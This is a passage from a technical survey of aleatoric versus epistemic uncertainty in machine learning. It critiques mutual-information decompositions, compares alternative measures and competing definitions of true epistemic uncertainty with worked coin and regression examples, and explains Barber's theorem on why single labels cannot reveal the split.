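Mutual information also violates A5, because it changes when a belief shifts without changing its spread. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference exists but is much smaller than they report. The difference grows as the belief moves toward 0 or 1, and an even spread from 0.6 to 1 has 0.068 bits.

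This behaviour comes from log loss, which penalizes an error of a given size more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. If two candidates predict 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.8 and 1, it is 0.11 bits. Under squared error, the expected regret is the same in both cases because the variance is the same. Requiring A5 therefore rules out log loss in favour of something like squared error, and that choice should depend on the application. For a rare disease, the difference between a risk of 0.1% and 2% may matter far more than that between 50% and 52%.

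Alamri and colleagues generalise this reply, arguing that researchers should derive uncertainty measures from the chosen model and loss rather than design them to satisfy axioms. Bickford-Smith and colleagues also start from a decision and its loss.

### The aleatoric estimate moves with the model's knowledge

The second objection is that conditional entropy can be positive even when the outcome involves no chance. Suppose the coin is two-headed, and a person who started with a uniform belief has seen ten tosses, all heads. She now gives heads a probability of 11/12. Her total uncertainty is 0.41 bits, of which 0.36 is conditional entropy and 0.05 is mutual information. The split attributes almost 90% of her uncertainty to chance, although this coin always lands heads.

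While epistemic uncertainty remains, conditional entropy can be higher or lower than the true aleatoric uncertainty, so it gives no bound on it. Before the first toss, the estimate of 0.72 bits was too high for a two-headed coin, whose true value is zero, and too low for a fair coin, whose true value is 1 bit.

One can reply that the estimate is right on average if the coins come from a mint that makes every bias equally often. Wimmer and colleagues accept the averaging in that case, but think it makes much less sense when the uniform belief represents a lack of knowledge. The regret argument does not justify the usual interpretation either, because the loss a person expects to remain after learning the true candidate can differ greatly from the randomness of the coin in her hand.

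### Whether the parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They consider a learner that has no data. An ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, because the learner could not know less, and so should an ideal measure of total uncertainty. If both measures have the same scale and the same maximum, the aleatoric part of the sum must be zero. But the outcome may well be random, in which case the true aleatoric uncertainty is above zero and the sum does not hold.

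Subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty may give at best a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty. As data accumulate, the total would fall towards the true aleatoric value, and this estimate would rise towards it.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false for the entropy split, because mutual information under a uniform belief starts at 0.28 bits, well short of its maximum. Sale and colleagues (2024) also use regret to justify adding the parts, since all of them describe expected losses under the same beliefs. The objection does succeed against anyone who puts the true aleatoric uncertainty into the same sum.

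However, the defence conflicts with the definition in most introductions, where epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this definition and the mutual-information measure are inconsistent, whichever properties one requires of the measure. Learning the truth can reduce a person's loss by a different amount than collecting more data would.

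### The experiments on images

Wimmer and colleagues looked for the same problems in networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which have ten classes each. On each dataset they compared a deep ensemble of ten networks with a Laplace approximation, for which they trained one network, fitted a normal distribution around its weights and drew ten sets of weights from it. They averaged the uncertainties over the test images and three training runs, and rescaled them so that 1 is the maximum.

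In the first experiment, they varied the share of the training data used from 1% to 100%. The test images stayed the same, so the true aleatoric uncertainty did too. They expected the estimate to rise towards the true value as the training data increased.

| Method and images | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
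| Laplace, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble, MNIST | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Laplace, MNIST | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.072 |

The aleatoric estimate fell in three of the four cases, and on CIFAR-10 it fell by more than 90%. The ensemble's epistemic estimate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.23 to 0.33 as the training data increased from 1% to 2%, before it began to fall. The two methods also disagreed on MNIST, where the epistemic estimate with 1% of the data was 0.017 for the ensemble and 0.766 for Laplace.

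In a second experiment, the researchers shrank the images to as little as 5% of their original resolution, which destroys most of the information in them. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.70, as one would hope, while its epistemic estimate fell from 0.07 to 0.04. On MNIST at the same resolution, nearly all of the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was aleatoric (0.76, against 0.006 epistemic), but more than half of the Laplace approximation's was epistemic (0.47, against 0.38 aleatoric).

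Both methods were also trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested on shapes that were nearly square. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate went up, but the Laplace method assigned most of the added uncertainty to the epistemic part. On irregular polygons, the ensemble raised both estimates, while the Laplace method raised almost only the epistemic one.

The falling aleatoric estimate is good evidence for the second objection, since the images did not become less ambiguous as the training set grew. The disagreement between methods is weaker evidence against the entropy formulas, because the researchers applied the same formulas to both methods and the difference must come from the second-order distributions. They also had no true uncertainty values for the images, and could only compare the results with their expectations.

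### Alternative measures

Researchers have proposed several replacements. The table shows the values of four of them and of the entropy split for the two beliefs from the main counterexample. Each cell gives the epistemic part, then the total. The measures use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Uniform belief | Even split between certain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
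| Mutual information (bits) | 0.28 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.17 of 0.5 | 0.5 of 0.5 |
| Distance-based | 0.25 of 0.5 | 0.5 of 0.5 |
| Pairwise divergence (bits) | 0.72 of 1.44 | infinite |
| Credal set, upper minus lower entropy (bits) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

**Label-wise variance.** Sale and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, add up the variance of each class probability across candidates:

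epistemic = Σ Var(θ(y)).

This measure satisfies both A5 and strict A3, but it still scores the uniform belief below the split one. Its results were close to those of mutual information on a common test, telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. It is weak on rare classes because a class with an average probability of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m). A class with an average of 1% can therefore contribute at most about 0.01, however much the candidates disagree. To correct this, Toure and Stephens divide each variance by 2m. The terms then add up approximately to the mutual information, but the measure no longer satisfies A5. They consider this worthwhile when the class that matters is rare, such as advanced eye disease.

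**Distance-based measures.** Sale and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, ask how far one would have to move the weight to reach the nearest belief that has no epistemic uncertainty, meaning one with all its weight on a single candidate q:

epistemic = min over q of E[½ Σ |θ(y) − q(y)|].

They prove that their measures satisfy all their own criteria, including the rewritten A2. But their total uncertainty is one minus the highest class probability in the average prediction, so it depends on the second-order distribution only through its average. Wimmer and colleagues criticised the entropy of the average prediction for the same feature.

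**Pairwise divergence.** Schweighofer and colleagues object that mutual information compares each candidate with the average prediction, as if the average were the truth. For the joke-shop coin the average is 50%, which neither candidate predicts. They compare the candidates with one another instead:

epistemic = E[D(θ, θ′)],

where θ and θ′ are two candidates drawn independently. This is the measure that Hofman and colleagues derive from a forecaster who announces a random candidate. In tests on the ImageNet photo collection, it usually separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better than mutual information did. With Monte Carlo dropout, the chance that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one rose from 68% to 72%. Its weakness is that a single ensemble member that gives a class zero probability can make the whole measure infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues regard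 an infinite value as the right answer for the split belief, but it leaves a developer with no way to rank such inputs.

**Credal sets.** A credal set is a set of candidate distributions with no weights attached. A person who knows nothing about a coin can then include every bias without claiming that all are equally likely. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe one way to measure its uncertainty:

epistemic = highest entropy in the set − lowest entropy in the set.

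The highest entropy in the credal set serves as the total uncertainty, the lowest as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. Complete ignorance then gets the maximum epistemic score of 1 bit, as A2 requires. The joke-shop coin gets the same score, because researchers usually require that a credal set containing two distributions also contain every mixture of them, so its set also covers all biases. The main weakness is that sets of equal width can get very different epistemic scores. The set of biases from 0.4 to 0.6 gets 0.03 bits, but the set from 0.8 to 1 gets 0.72 bits, a far worse violation of A5 than that of mutual information. The older generalised Hartley measure equals the width of the interval when there are two classes, so it gives both sets 0.2 bits, but the aleatoric part must then be obtained by subtraction. Hofman and colleagues note that, for credal sets,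 whichever part is obtained by subtraction violates most of the desirable properties.

Researchers are still proposing alternatives, including for numerical outcomes. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) bases its measures on the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability. These measures satisfy a similar list of properties, though only the weak form of the one about spreads, and their total uncertainty can fall when a belief is spread out. None of these proposals has displaced the entropy split. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, acknowledges the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues but still describes the split as standard practice.

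## Four definitions of the true epistemic uncertainty

Checking any uncertainty measure requires a correct value to compare its output with. For aleatoric uncertainty, researchers largely agree that this value is the entropy of p\*(y|x) under log loss and the variance of p\*(y|x) under squared error. If a positive outcome has a true probability of 0.8, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, regardless of what any model predicts.

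Researchers disagree on the correct value for epistemic uncertainty. Most describe it as a lack of knowledge of p\*, but one can measure that lack by how many possibilities the data leave open, or by how far the prediction is from the truth. A prediction can be close to the truth by luck, so the two measurements can differ widely.

### The candidates

The definitions are easiest to compare for an outcome that is either positive (1) or negative (0), with squared error as the loss. Let p be the true probability of a positive outcome at some input, and f the probability that the deployed predictor announces. Its expected loss is

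p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The p(1 − p) part is the aleatoric uncertainty, which no predictor can avoid. The remaining part, (f − p)², is the regret. Let θ be a value of p that is still possible given the data, and let θ̄ be the posterior mean of θ.

**Posterior spread** is the usual Bayesian definition, and the same quantity as the epistemic part of the variance split:

epistemic = Var(θ).

The true epistemic uncertainty depends on which posterior is used to define it. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* separates the model's posterior from the reference posterior, which follows from the prior and noise that actually produced the data. The two match only if the model has the right prior and noise and computes its posterior exactly.

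**Regret** compares the deployed prediction with the one real truth:

epistemic = (f − p)².

*DEUP* (2021) defines epistemic uncertainty this way for any loss. Its method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first one's errors.

**Repeated-training regret** averages over the training sets the developer might have drawn. Imagine drawing a fresh dataset, training the same kind of model from a fresh random start, and doing this again and again. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) uses the resulting spread of predictions as a reference distribution for judging a model's own second-order distribution. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the spread is only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because all the trained models may be wrong in the same direction. They add the squared bias:

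epistemic = (average of f − p)² + Var(f).

The variance splits further into a procedural component, due to random starts and data order, and a data component, due to which dataset was drawn. With D for the dataset and s for the random start,

Var(f) = average over D of Var(f given D) + Var over D of (average of f over s).

All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement can reflect only the procedural component.

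**Posterior regret** keeps the actual dataset and averages over the truths that it leaves open. *A Ground-Truth Framework* starts from posterior risk, the expected loss of the deployed predictor under the reference posterior, and subtracts the aleatoric part. Two terms remain:

epistemic = Var(θ) + (f − θ̄)².

The variance is the spread of the reference posterior. The other term, which the paper calls the deployment gap, is the squared distance between the deployed prediction and the posterior mean. For other losses, the corresponding divergence replaces the squares in all four definitions.

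### One example, four answers

Suppose the true probability of a positive label at some input is 0.8, and three of the four training observations at that input are positive. The deployed predictor outputs the observed frequency, 0.75. Suppose also that the prior over the true probability is uniform between 0 and 1.

To calculate the posterior spread, we start from the uniform prior, which is a Beta distribution with parameters (1, 1). Each positive observation adds 1 to the first parameter and each negative one adds 1 to the second, so the posterior is Beta(4, 2). Its mean is 4/6, or 0.667, and its variance is (4 × 2)/(6² × 7) = 8/252, or 0.032.

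The regret is (0.75 − 0.8)² = 0.0025, less than a tenth as large.

The repeated-training regret is computed over many possible sets of four observations, each positive with probability 0.8. The observed frequency averages 0.8 across these sets, so it has zero bias, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.040. Counting involves no random starts, so all of this variance belongs to the data component.

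The deployed prediction is 0.75 − 0.667 = 0.083 above the posterior mean, and the square of this difference is 0.007. Adding the posterior variance of 0.032 gives a posterior regret of 0.039.

The aleatoric part of the posterior risk is 0.190, the average of θ(1 − θ) over the posterior. It is not 0.16 either, because the learner does not know that the true probability is 0.8. The total posterior risk is therefore 0.229.

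Three of the answers are close to each other only by coincidence. The table repeats the calculation for other possible results of the same four observations.

| Definition | 2 of 4 positive, prediction 0.5 | 3 of 4 positive, prediction 0.75 | 4 of 4 positive, prediction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior spread | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Regret | 0.090 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
| Repeated-training regret | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
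| Posterior regret | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.048 |

The repeated-training regret is the same in every column because it describes the training procedure, not the data that the developer happens to have. *A Ground-Truth Framework* objects that a model trained on an unlucky sample with gaps therefore gets the same value as one trained on a good sample. When all four observations are positive, the posterior spread falls because the range of plausible truths narrows, but the posterior regret rises because it penalizes predicting with certainty after only four observations.

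Three of the four definitions use the same quantity, (f − p)². Regret fixes both the true probability p and the dataset. Repeated-training regret fixes p and averages over datasets, while posterior regret fixes the dataset and averages over p. Averaged over both under the uniform prior, all three equal 0.042. The fourth definition, the posterior spread, averages 0.028 because it leaves out the squared distance between the observed frequency and the posterior mean.

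If the deployed prediction is the posterior mean, the deployment gap is zero and only the spread remains. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, prove that if the penalty for answering is the regret, such a predictor should decline to answer when its expected regret exceeds the penalty for declining.

In their example, the outcome follows a straight line with noise variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², and most inputs lie near zero. At x = 0 the noise variance alone is 2.66. A predictor that abstains whenever its total uncertainty exceeds 2 therefore abstains on every input above about −1.1, which covers most of the data. A predictor that uses only epistemic uncertainty still makes predictions there, because ten training examples determine the line well near their centre.

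The example also shows that the two uncertainties are related, even when both are known exactly. The repeated-training regret, 0.8 × 0.2 / 4, is the aleatoric variance divided by the number of observations. Noisier outcomes make the truth harder to learn, so inputs with more of one uncertainty often have more of the other. A method can therefore separate the two correctly and still give estimates that rise and fall together.

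The definitions also differ in what an experimenter needs to compute them. Regret requires p\* at each input, which researchers approximate with repeated human labels. Repeated-training regret requires drawing new datasets, as in a simulation. Posterior regret requires the prior, which is available only when the experimenter has generated the outcomes.

### Cases that separate the definitions

**A lucky prediction.** A mint makes coins of every bias equally often, and one untossed coin happens to be fair. With no data, a predictor outputs 0.5 by default. Its regret is zero, and so is its repeated-training regret, because it would output 0.5 every time. The posterior spread and the posterior regret are both 1/12, or about 0.083.

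*A Ground-Truth Framework* criticizes regret because it can be zero where data are scarce, even though the learner cannot know that it has found the truth. The objection is fair if "uncertainty" describes the learner's state of knowledge, since someone can guess a country's capital correctly and still be unsure of it. But regret is the right quantity for someone who cares about losses, because a lucky prediction adds no loss. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) recommends regret when the uncertainty should match the risk of one particular predictor.

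This defect affects testing. In the worked example, a learner that reported its expected regret perfectly would report 0.039, while the actual regret was 0.0025, so scoring it against the actual regret at that one input would count a large error. These chance differences average out over many inputs, but even a perfect estimate of expected regret will not rank individual inputs exactly by their actual regret.

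**A confident model that is too simple.** Suppose the input x is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the outcome is x² plus noise with a variance of 1. A developer fits a straight line to 10,000 examples. The best line is flat at a height of 2/3, but the true average at x = 0 is 0, so the squared error there is 4/9, or about 0.44. With 10,000 examples there is little doubt about which line fits best, so the posterior variance of the line's height at x = 0 is only about 0.0001. The other three definitions give about 0.44.

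| Definition | Untossed fair coin, prediction 0.5 | Straight line, 10,000 examples | Straight line, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior spread | 0.083 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Repeated-training regret | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Posterior regret | 0.083 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Only posterior regret is high in every column, but it requires a correct prior over possible truths. Such a prior makes sense for a coin from a known mint, but it is not clear what the correct prior over ways of labelling photographs would be, or whether one exists. Posterior regret works as a standard for experiments in which somebody has chosen the prior, though the results may depend on that choice.

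The missing 0.44 usually ends up in the aleatoric estimate. A developer who estimates the noise at x = 0 from the errors around the line gets 1 + 0.44 = 1.44 instead of 1. Jiménez and colleagues expect the same in neural networks, but for a different reason. A large network can represent almost any function, so its model class is rarely too simple, but limited training data and regularization, which discourages complicated fits, can still cause systematic errors. A network that also predicts its own noise level will tend to include these errors in its noise estimate.

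**Unlimited data and the wrong model class.** Even with unlimited examples, the line is wrong by 0.44. This error is aleatoric if epistemic uncertainty is defined as what more data can remove, but epistemic if aleatoric uncertainty is defined as the variance of p\*(y|x). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes the second view and calls the error a systematic epistemic uncertainty, which remains until someone corrects the modelling assumptions.

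Alamri and colleagues tested this case on a problem where the truth was known. A curved boundary separated two classes, and they compared a neural network that could represent the curve with a logistic regression limited to a straight boundary. They repeated each run 100 times. As the training set grew, the network's predictions approached the truth and its uncertainty approached the true uncertainty. The logistic regression levelled off, and even with the best straight boundary its uncertainty stayed above the true uncertainty.

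They then varied the size of the network. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden units were also too uncertain, and adding units removed the excess. Someone who looked only at the effect of more data would have mistaken this excess for noise. With 200 examples, wide networks became overconfident, and the predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width.

More data can also make a model more uncertain. Alamri and colleagues' network was overconfident when it had few examples, and its uncertainty rose as it learned. They conclude that one should ask which resource (data, a larger model class or more computation) would reduce the uncertainty, not just whether it is reducible.

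Epistemic uncertainty depends on where the training data lie as well as how much there is. The main example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* has two inputs, 0 and 1. At input 0 the label is a fair coin toss. At input 1 it always equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from input 0, so they contain no information about the hidden bit. A predictor that outputs 0.5 at input 1 has a squared error 0.25 above the unavoidable error, and all four definitions give this value. Adding any number of examples from input 0 would leave it unchanged, but one example from input 1 would reduce it to zero.

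This is a counterexample to "epistemic uncertainty is what more data can remove", because the uncertainty is entirely due to ignorance, yet more of the usual kind of data cannot reduce it. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from another source would remove. The division is sharp only when none of the training data comes from input 1. If a small share does, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If only one in a million training photographs shows a hairless cat, the situation is practically the same as if none did.

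Data can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two hidden bits are fair and independent, and one of them is the outcome to predict. Knowing the other bit would not help, so none of the uncertainty about the outcome is epistemic. A sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal. The outcome is as uncertain as before, but knowing the other bit would now reveal it, so the mutual information between the two rises from zero to one bit.

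### Starting from the decision

Bickford-Smith and colleagues go further, concluding from such conflicts that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to discuss. In their view, that includes at least four things: how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how much the outcomes themselves vary.

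They count several distinct quantities that researchers call aleatoric, including the entropy of the model's prediction after unlimited data, the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the conditional entropy of the current model. These coincide in special cases but generally differ. Researchers also use "epistemic" for the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the mutual information, and the entropy of the model's parameters. The entropy of the parameters can be large even when more data would not change the predictions, because different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function.

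Their replacement defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from her best action, given the model's current beliefs. The loss measures the consequences of her decision. This extends the earlier argument about the forecaster to any decision, so the measure of uncertainty depends on the decision she faces.

The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty when the model receives more data. Calculating it requires the loss, the learning method and a policy for collecting data. In the two-input example, uncertainty about input 1 is reducible if the policy samples both inputs, but not if it samples only input 0. The learning method matters because training a real network does not exactly perform a Bayesian update.

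In the worked example, a learner that predicts the posterior mean, 0.667, has an uncertainty of 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222. With unlimited data it would predict 0.8 and have an uncertainty of 0.16, so the reducible part is 0.062, a fifth number that is about twice the posterior spread. Bickford-Smith and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the posterior spread and the mutual information are estimates of the long-run reduction. These estimates are based on the future data that the learner's current posterior predicts, and those predictions may be wrong.

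The reduction can also be negative. A learner that predicts a probability of 1 after four positives has an uncertainty of zero, which rises to 0.16 with unlimited data.

They measured the error of these estimates on very simple models that allow exact Bayesian updating and are guaranteed to converge to the truth. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, they compared the mutual information with the actual long-run fall in entropy, averaging over 50 random seeds. With few observations, the mutual information could be far from the long-run fall. It was closer to the information that the next observation would give about the parameters. This may explain why choosing examples by mutual information (BALD) works better in active learning than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in the set-ups they studied. When choosing the next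 label, the information it will give matters more than the long-run fall in entropy.

Bickford-Smith and colleagues treat the regret, (f − p)², as a measure of predictive performance rather than uncertainty. An evaluator computes it from outside data, and it cannot be derived from the model's beliefs alone. This avoids the dispute over lucky predictions, since a lucky model can be both uncertain and accurate.

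The weakness of the framework is that a model's uncertainty counts as irreducible if the model fails to learn from data. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25 however much data it is trained on, so none of it is reducible, although its regret in the example is 0.09. The measure is correct that more data won't reduce that model's uncertainty, but a developer would want to know that another model could do better. Bickford-Smith and colleagues insist on external evaluation for this reason, and they recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic amount of new data instead of an infinite amount.

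### Nine schools of thought

The ICLR Blogposts essay by Kirchhof and colleagues lists nine conflicting schools of thought and proposes no new framework. Four define epistemic uncertainty by how many models fit the data, how much those models disagree, how far the input lies from the training data, or what is left after subtracting the aleatoric part from the total. Two define aleatoric uncertainty, either as the variance of the outcome at each input or as the risk that the best model in the chosen class would still have with unlimited data. The other three treat the words as labels for what a practitioner intends to reduce, or replace the split with a list of sources or a separate measure for each task.

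Having two definitions of aleatoric uncertainty limits the agreement described at the start of this section. For the straight line at x = 0, the variance of the outcome is 1 and the risk of the best line is 1.44. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as what remains after subtracting aleatoric uncertainty, it is 0.44 when a researcher subtracts the variance and 0 when they subtract the risk.

Distance from the training data gives no fixed value for the belief split evenly between two certain outcomes, the case that divides supporters and critics of mutual information, because the value depends on how many training examples lie near the input. For the straight line, the distance would be low at x = 0, where a third of the examples lie, although the prediction there is badly wrong. A low distance therefore shows only that the model has had the chance to learn.

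The conflict is partly about what counts as knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, connects the argument over reducibility to the old disagreement between frequentists and Bayesians. Regret and repeated-training regret follow the frequentist view in assuming one fixed truth, while the posterior definitions follow the Bayesian view in treating the truth itself as uncertain.

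### The case for keeping the two words

All four definitions assign zero epistemic uncertainty to a learner that knows p\*(y|x) and predicts it, however random the outcome is, and all four use the same p\* to define the aleatoric uncertainty that remains. They disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty to assign to a learner that does not know p\*. This disagreement is serious, but it is about how to measure ignorance, not whether ignorance differs from randomness.

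Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues made a related defence in 2026, arguing that the alleged failures belong to "particular mathematical frameworks" and not to the distinction itself. This is convincing for the straight line, where the contradiction came from using "irreducible" as a definition and disappears once we define aleatoric uncertainty by p\* at fixed inputs. It is less convincing as a reply to Bickford-Smith and colleagues, who object that people use one word for several well-defined quantities.

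The distinction is also still useful in practice, since asking which resource would reduce the uncertainty is a more precise way of asking whether more data would help. The ICLR Blogposts essay is sceptical of a strict division, but it suggests keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as broad headings and always defining exactly what one means and which problem the estimate should solve. For a test against ground truth, that means stating the loss, the inputs, the model class, and whether the average is over datasets, possible truths or neither. Otherwise, two experiments can both report how well a method recovers "the true epistemic uncertainty" while using targets that differ by a factor of sixteen, as in the worked example.

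## Why one label per input cannot reveal the split

A thought experiment shows that no amount of ordinary test data, with one label per input, is enough to check the aleatoric part of a split, even though the true aleatoric uncertainty depends only on p\*(y|x). The epistemic part therefore can't be found by subtracting a verified aleatoric part from the total.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose each photograph has a label, 0 or 1. In world A, someone tosses a fair coin each time a photograph needs a label. In world B, someone tossed a fair coin once for every possible photograph, recorded the results in a catalogue, and has read labels from it ever since. In world A, a person who knew p\* still could not predict a label, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. In world B, knowing p\* means knowing the catalogue, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 bits.

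A researcher who has not seen the catalogue now receives n different photographs with one label each. In world A, every sequence of n labels has probability 1/2ⁿ. The same is true in world B, because each catalogue entry came from its own toss. The labels therefore contain no information about which world produced them, and neither a larger sample nor a better algorithm will help the researcher tell the two worlds apart.

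No method can estimate the aleatoric uncertainty accurately in both worlds. If its estimate is *a* bits, its error is 1 − *a* in world A and *a* in world B. These errors add up to 1 bit, so the method is wrong by at least half a bit in one of the worlds. A method that ignores the data and always answers half a bit is never wrong by more than that.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose each photograph has its own coin, with a probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its labels come from tossing that coin. The average aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.72 bits, but with only one label per photograph, the labels still look like fair coin tosses. The same is true of any set of probabilities that average 50% and follow no pattern across photographs, so the data are compatible with every average aleatoric uncertainty from 0 to 1 bit.

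The argument relies on three assumptions: each input has one label, no input recurs, and nothing is known about how p\* varies between similar inputs. If each input had a second label, the worlds would be easy to tell apart, because the two labels would always match in world B but only half the time in world A.

If inputs recur, the data already contain repeated labels. For example, if the input is a patient's age in years, a large dataset has thousands of 60-year-olds. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) similarly contrast tossing one coin many times, which gives frequencies, with ordinary machine learning, where one can assume at most one observation per input. Repeats can be rare even when the number of possible inputs is finite. If a researcher draws 1,000 examples from a billion equally likely inputs,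 the chance that any input appears twice is below 0.1%.

If similar inputs have similar probabilities, the labels of neighbouring photographs can stand in for repeated labels. This smoothness assumption rules out world B, where the labels of two nearly identical photographs are unrelated. How much it helps depends on the number of input dimensions, d. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate as proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)) when p\* changes at a limited rate. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data in one dimension, 4,096 times as much in ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. The error can fall faster if the inputs vary in only a few ways, as photographs may.

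Smoothness is often a reasonable assumption, since a random catalogue does not decide which photographs show cats. But single labels cannot confirm it, because world A, which satisfies it, and world B, which violates it, produce data that look the same. How a network splits the uncertainty therefore depends partly on how it generalises from one photograph to another.

### What calibration and test loss measure

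Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that 70% of the events with a forecast of 70% happen. Calibration is a common test of predicted probabilities, but it checks only the total uncertainty. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated in both worlds, because half of the labels in each world are 1.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains this by defining calibration over groups of inputs. A calibrated model gives each input the average of p\* over all the inputs it does not distinguish from that one. A 50% forecast for a coin may therefore be an average over coins biased towards heads and coins biased towards tails.

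This can happen even when the rule behind the labels is not random. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The scans it scores at 50% may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. In the second case the doctors' rule is sensible, but for this model it works like the catalogue.

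Test loss has the same limitation. The expected squared error at an input is the aleatoric part, p(1 − p), plus the regret, (f − p)², where p is the true probability and f the forecast. From test data we can estimate the average of this sum, but not of its two parts. A constant forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 + 0 in world A and 0 + 0.25 in world B. The table gives the corresponding figures for log loss.

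| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Regret of a constant 50% forecast | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Share of labels equal to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Test log loss of the forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chance that two labels for one photograph agree | 50% | 100% |

Test loss gives an upper bound on the average aleatoric uncertainty. If some classifier reaches an average log loss of 0.2 bits, the average aleatoric uncertainty cannot exceed 0.2 bits, and any loss above that in a worse classifier must be regret. Test loss gives no lower bound above zero, because the labels could always come from a catalogue that fixes one label for each input, in which case the remaining 0.2 bits would also be regret.

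Checking calibration within subgroups, such as dark photographs or photographs from one camera, can expose a pattern the model has missed. In world B this check would expose no pattern, because about half the labels are 1 in any large subgroup chosen without looking at the catalogue.

### Barber's theorem

Barber turned the problem into a theorem about confidence intervals. Let P be the data-generating distribution, with inputs consisting of d numbers and outcomes equal to 0 or 1, and let p(x) be the true probability of outcome 1 at input x. An algorithm receives n independent examples from P and returns a set C(X) of plausible values of p(X) for a new input X. It provides a distribution-free confidence interval at level 1 − α if

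Pr[p(X) ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α for every distribution P.

This is a weak requirement, because the interval only has to be right on average over datasets and new inputs. Barber proves two consequences for every nonatomic P, meaning a distribution that gives no single point a positive probability, so that inputs do not recur:

1. The interval must also contain the outcome itself: Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α, where Y is the outcome at X.
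2. The expected length of C(X) is at least L, a number that depends on α and on how p(X) is distributed across inputs, but not on n.

If p(X) equals t at every input, with t at most one half, then L is 1 − α/(2t) when α is below t, and t/(2α) when α is between t and one half. A value of t above one half gives the same L as 1 − t. If p(X) varies, inputs with different probabilities can have different error rates, as long as the rates average at most α. L is then the smallest average of the constant-case value that any such choice of rates gives.

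| True probability at every input | Minimum expected length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

So in world A, a 90% interval must average at least 0.9 in length on a scale from 0 to 1, even with a billion examples. An algorithm can achieve this minimum without any data by returning the whole range nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise.

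The proof generalizes the two worlds. Barber draws a very long list of inputs from P and attaches a fixed number between 0 and 1 to each, chosen so that they average p(x). Examples from this list almost never repeat an input, so they look like examples from P. But the true probability at each listed input is the attached number, and the interval must contain it. If the attached numbers are all 0 or 1, as in the catalogue, the interval must contain those endpoints.

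An estimate of p can still be accurate under the theorem. In world A, a simple method will estimate the 50% almost perfectly, but nobody can give that estimate a narrow margin of error that is also valid in worlds like B. The limit matters less when outcomes are nearly certain, because L is then close to zero. Barber also constructs intervals whose length approaches L whenever some method can learn p(x) from enough data, so the bound cannot be improved in those cases.

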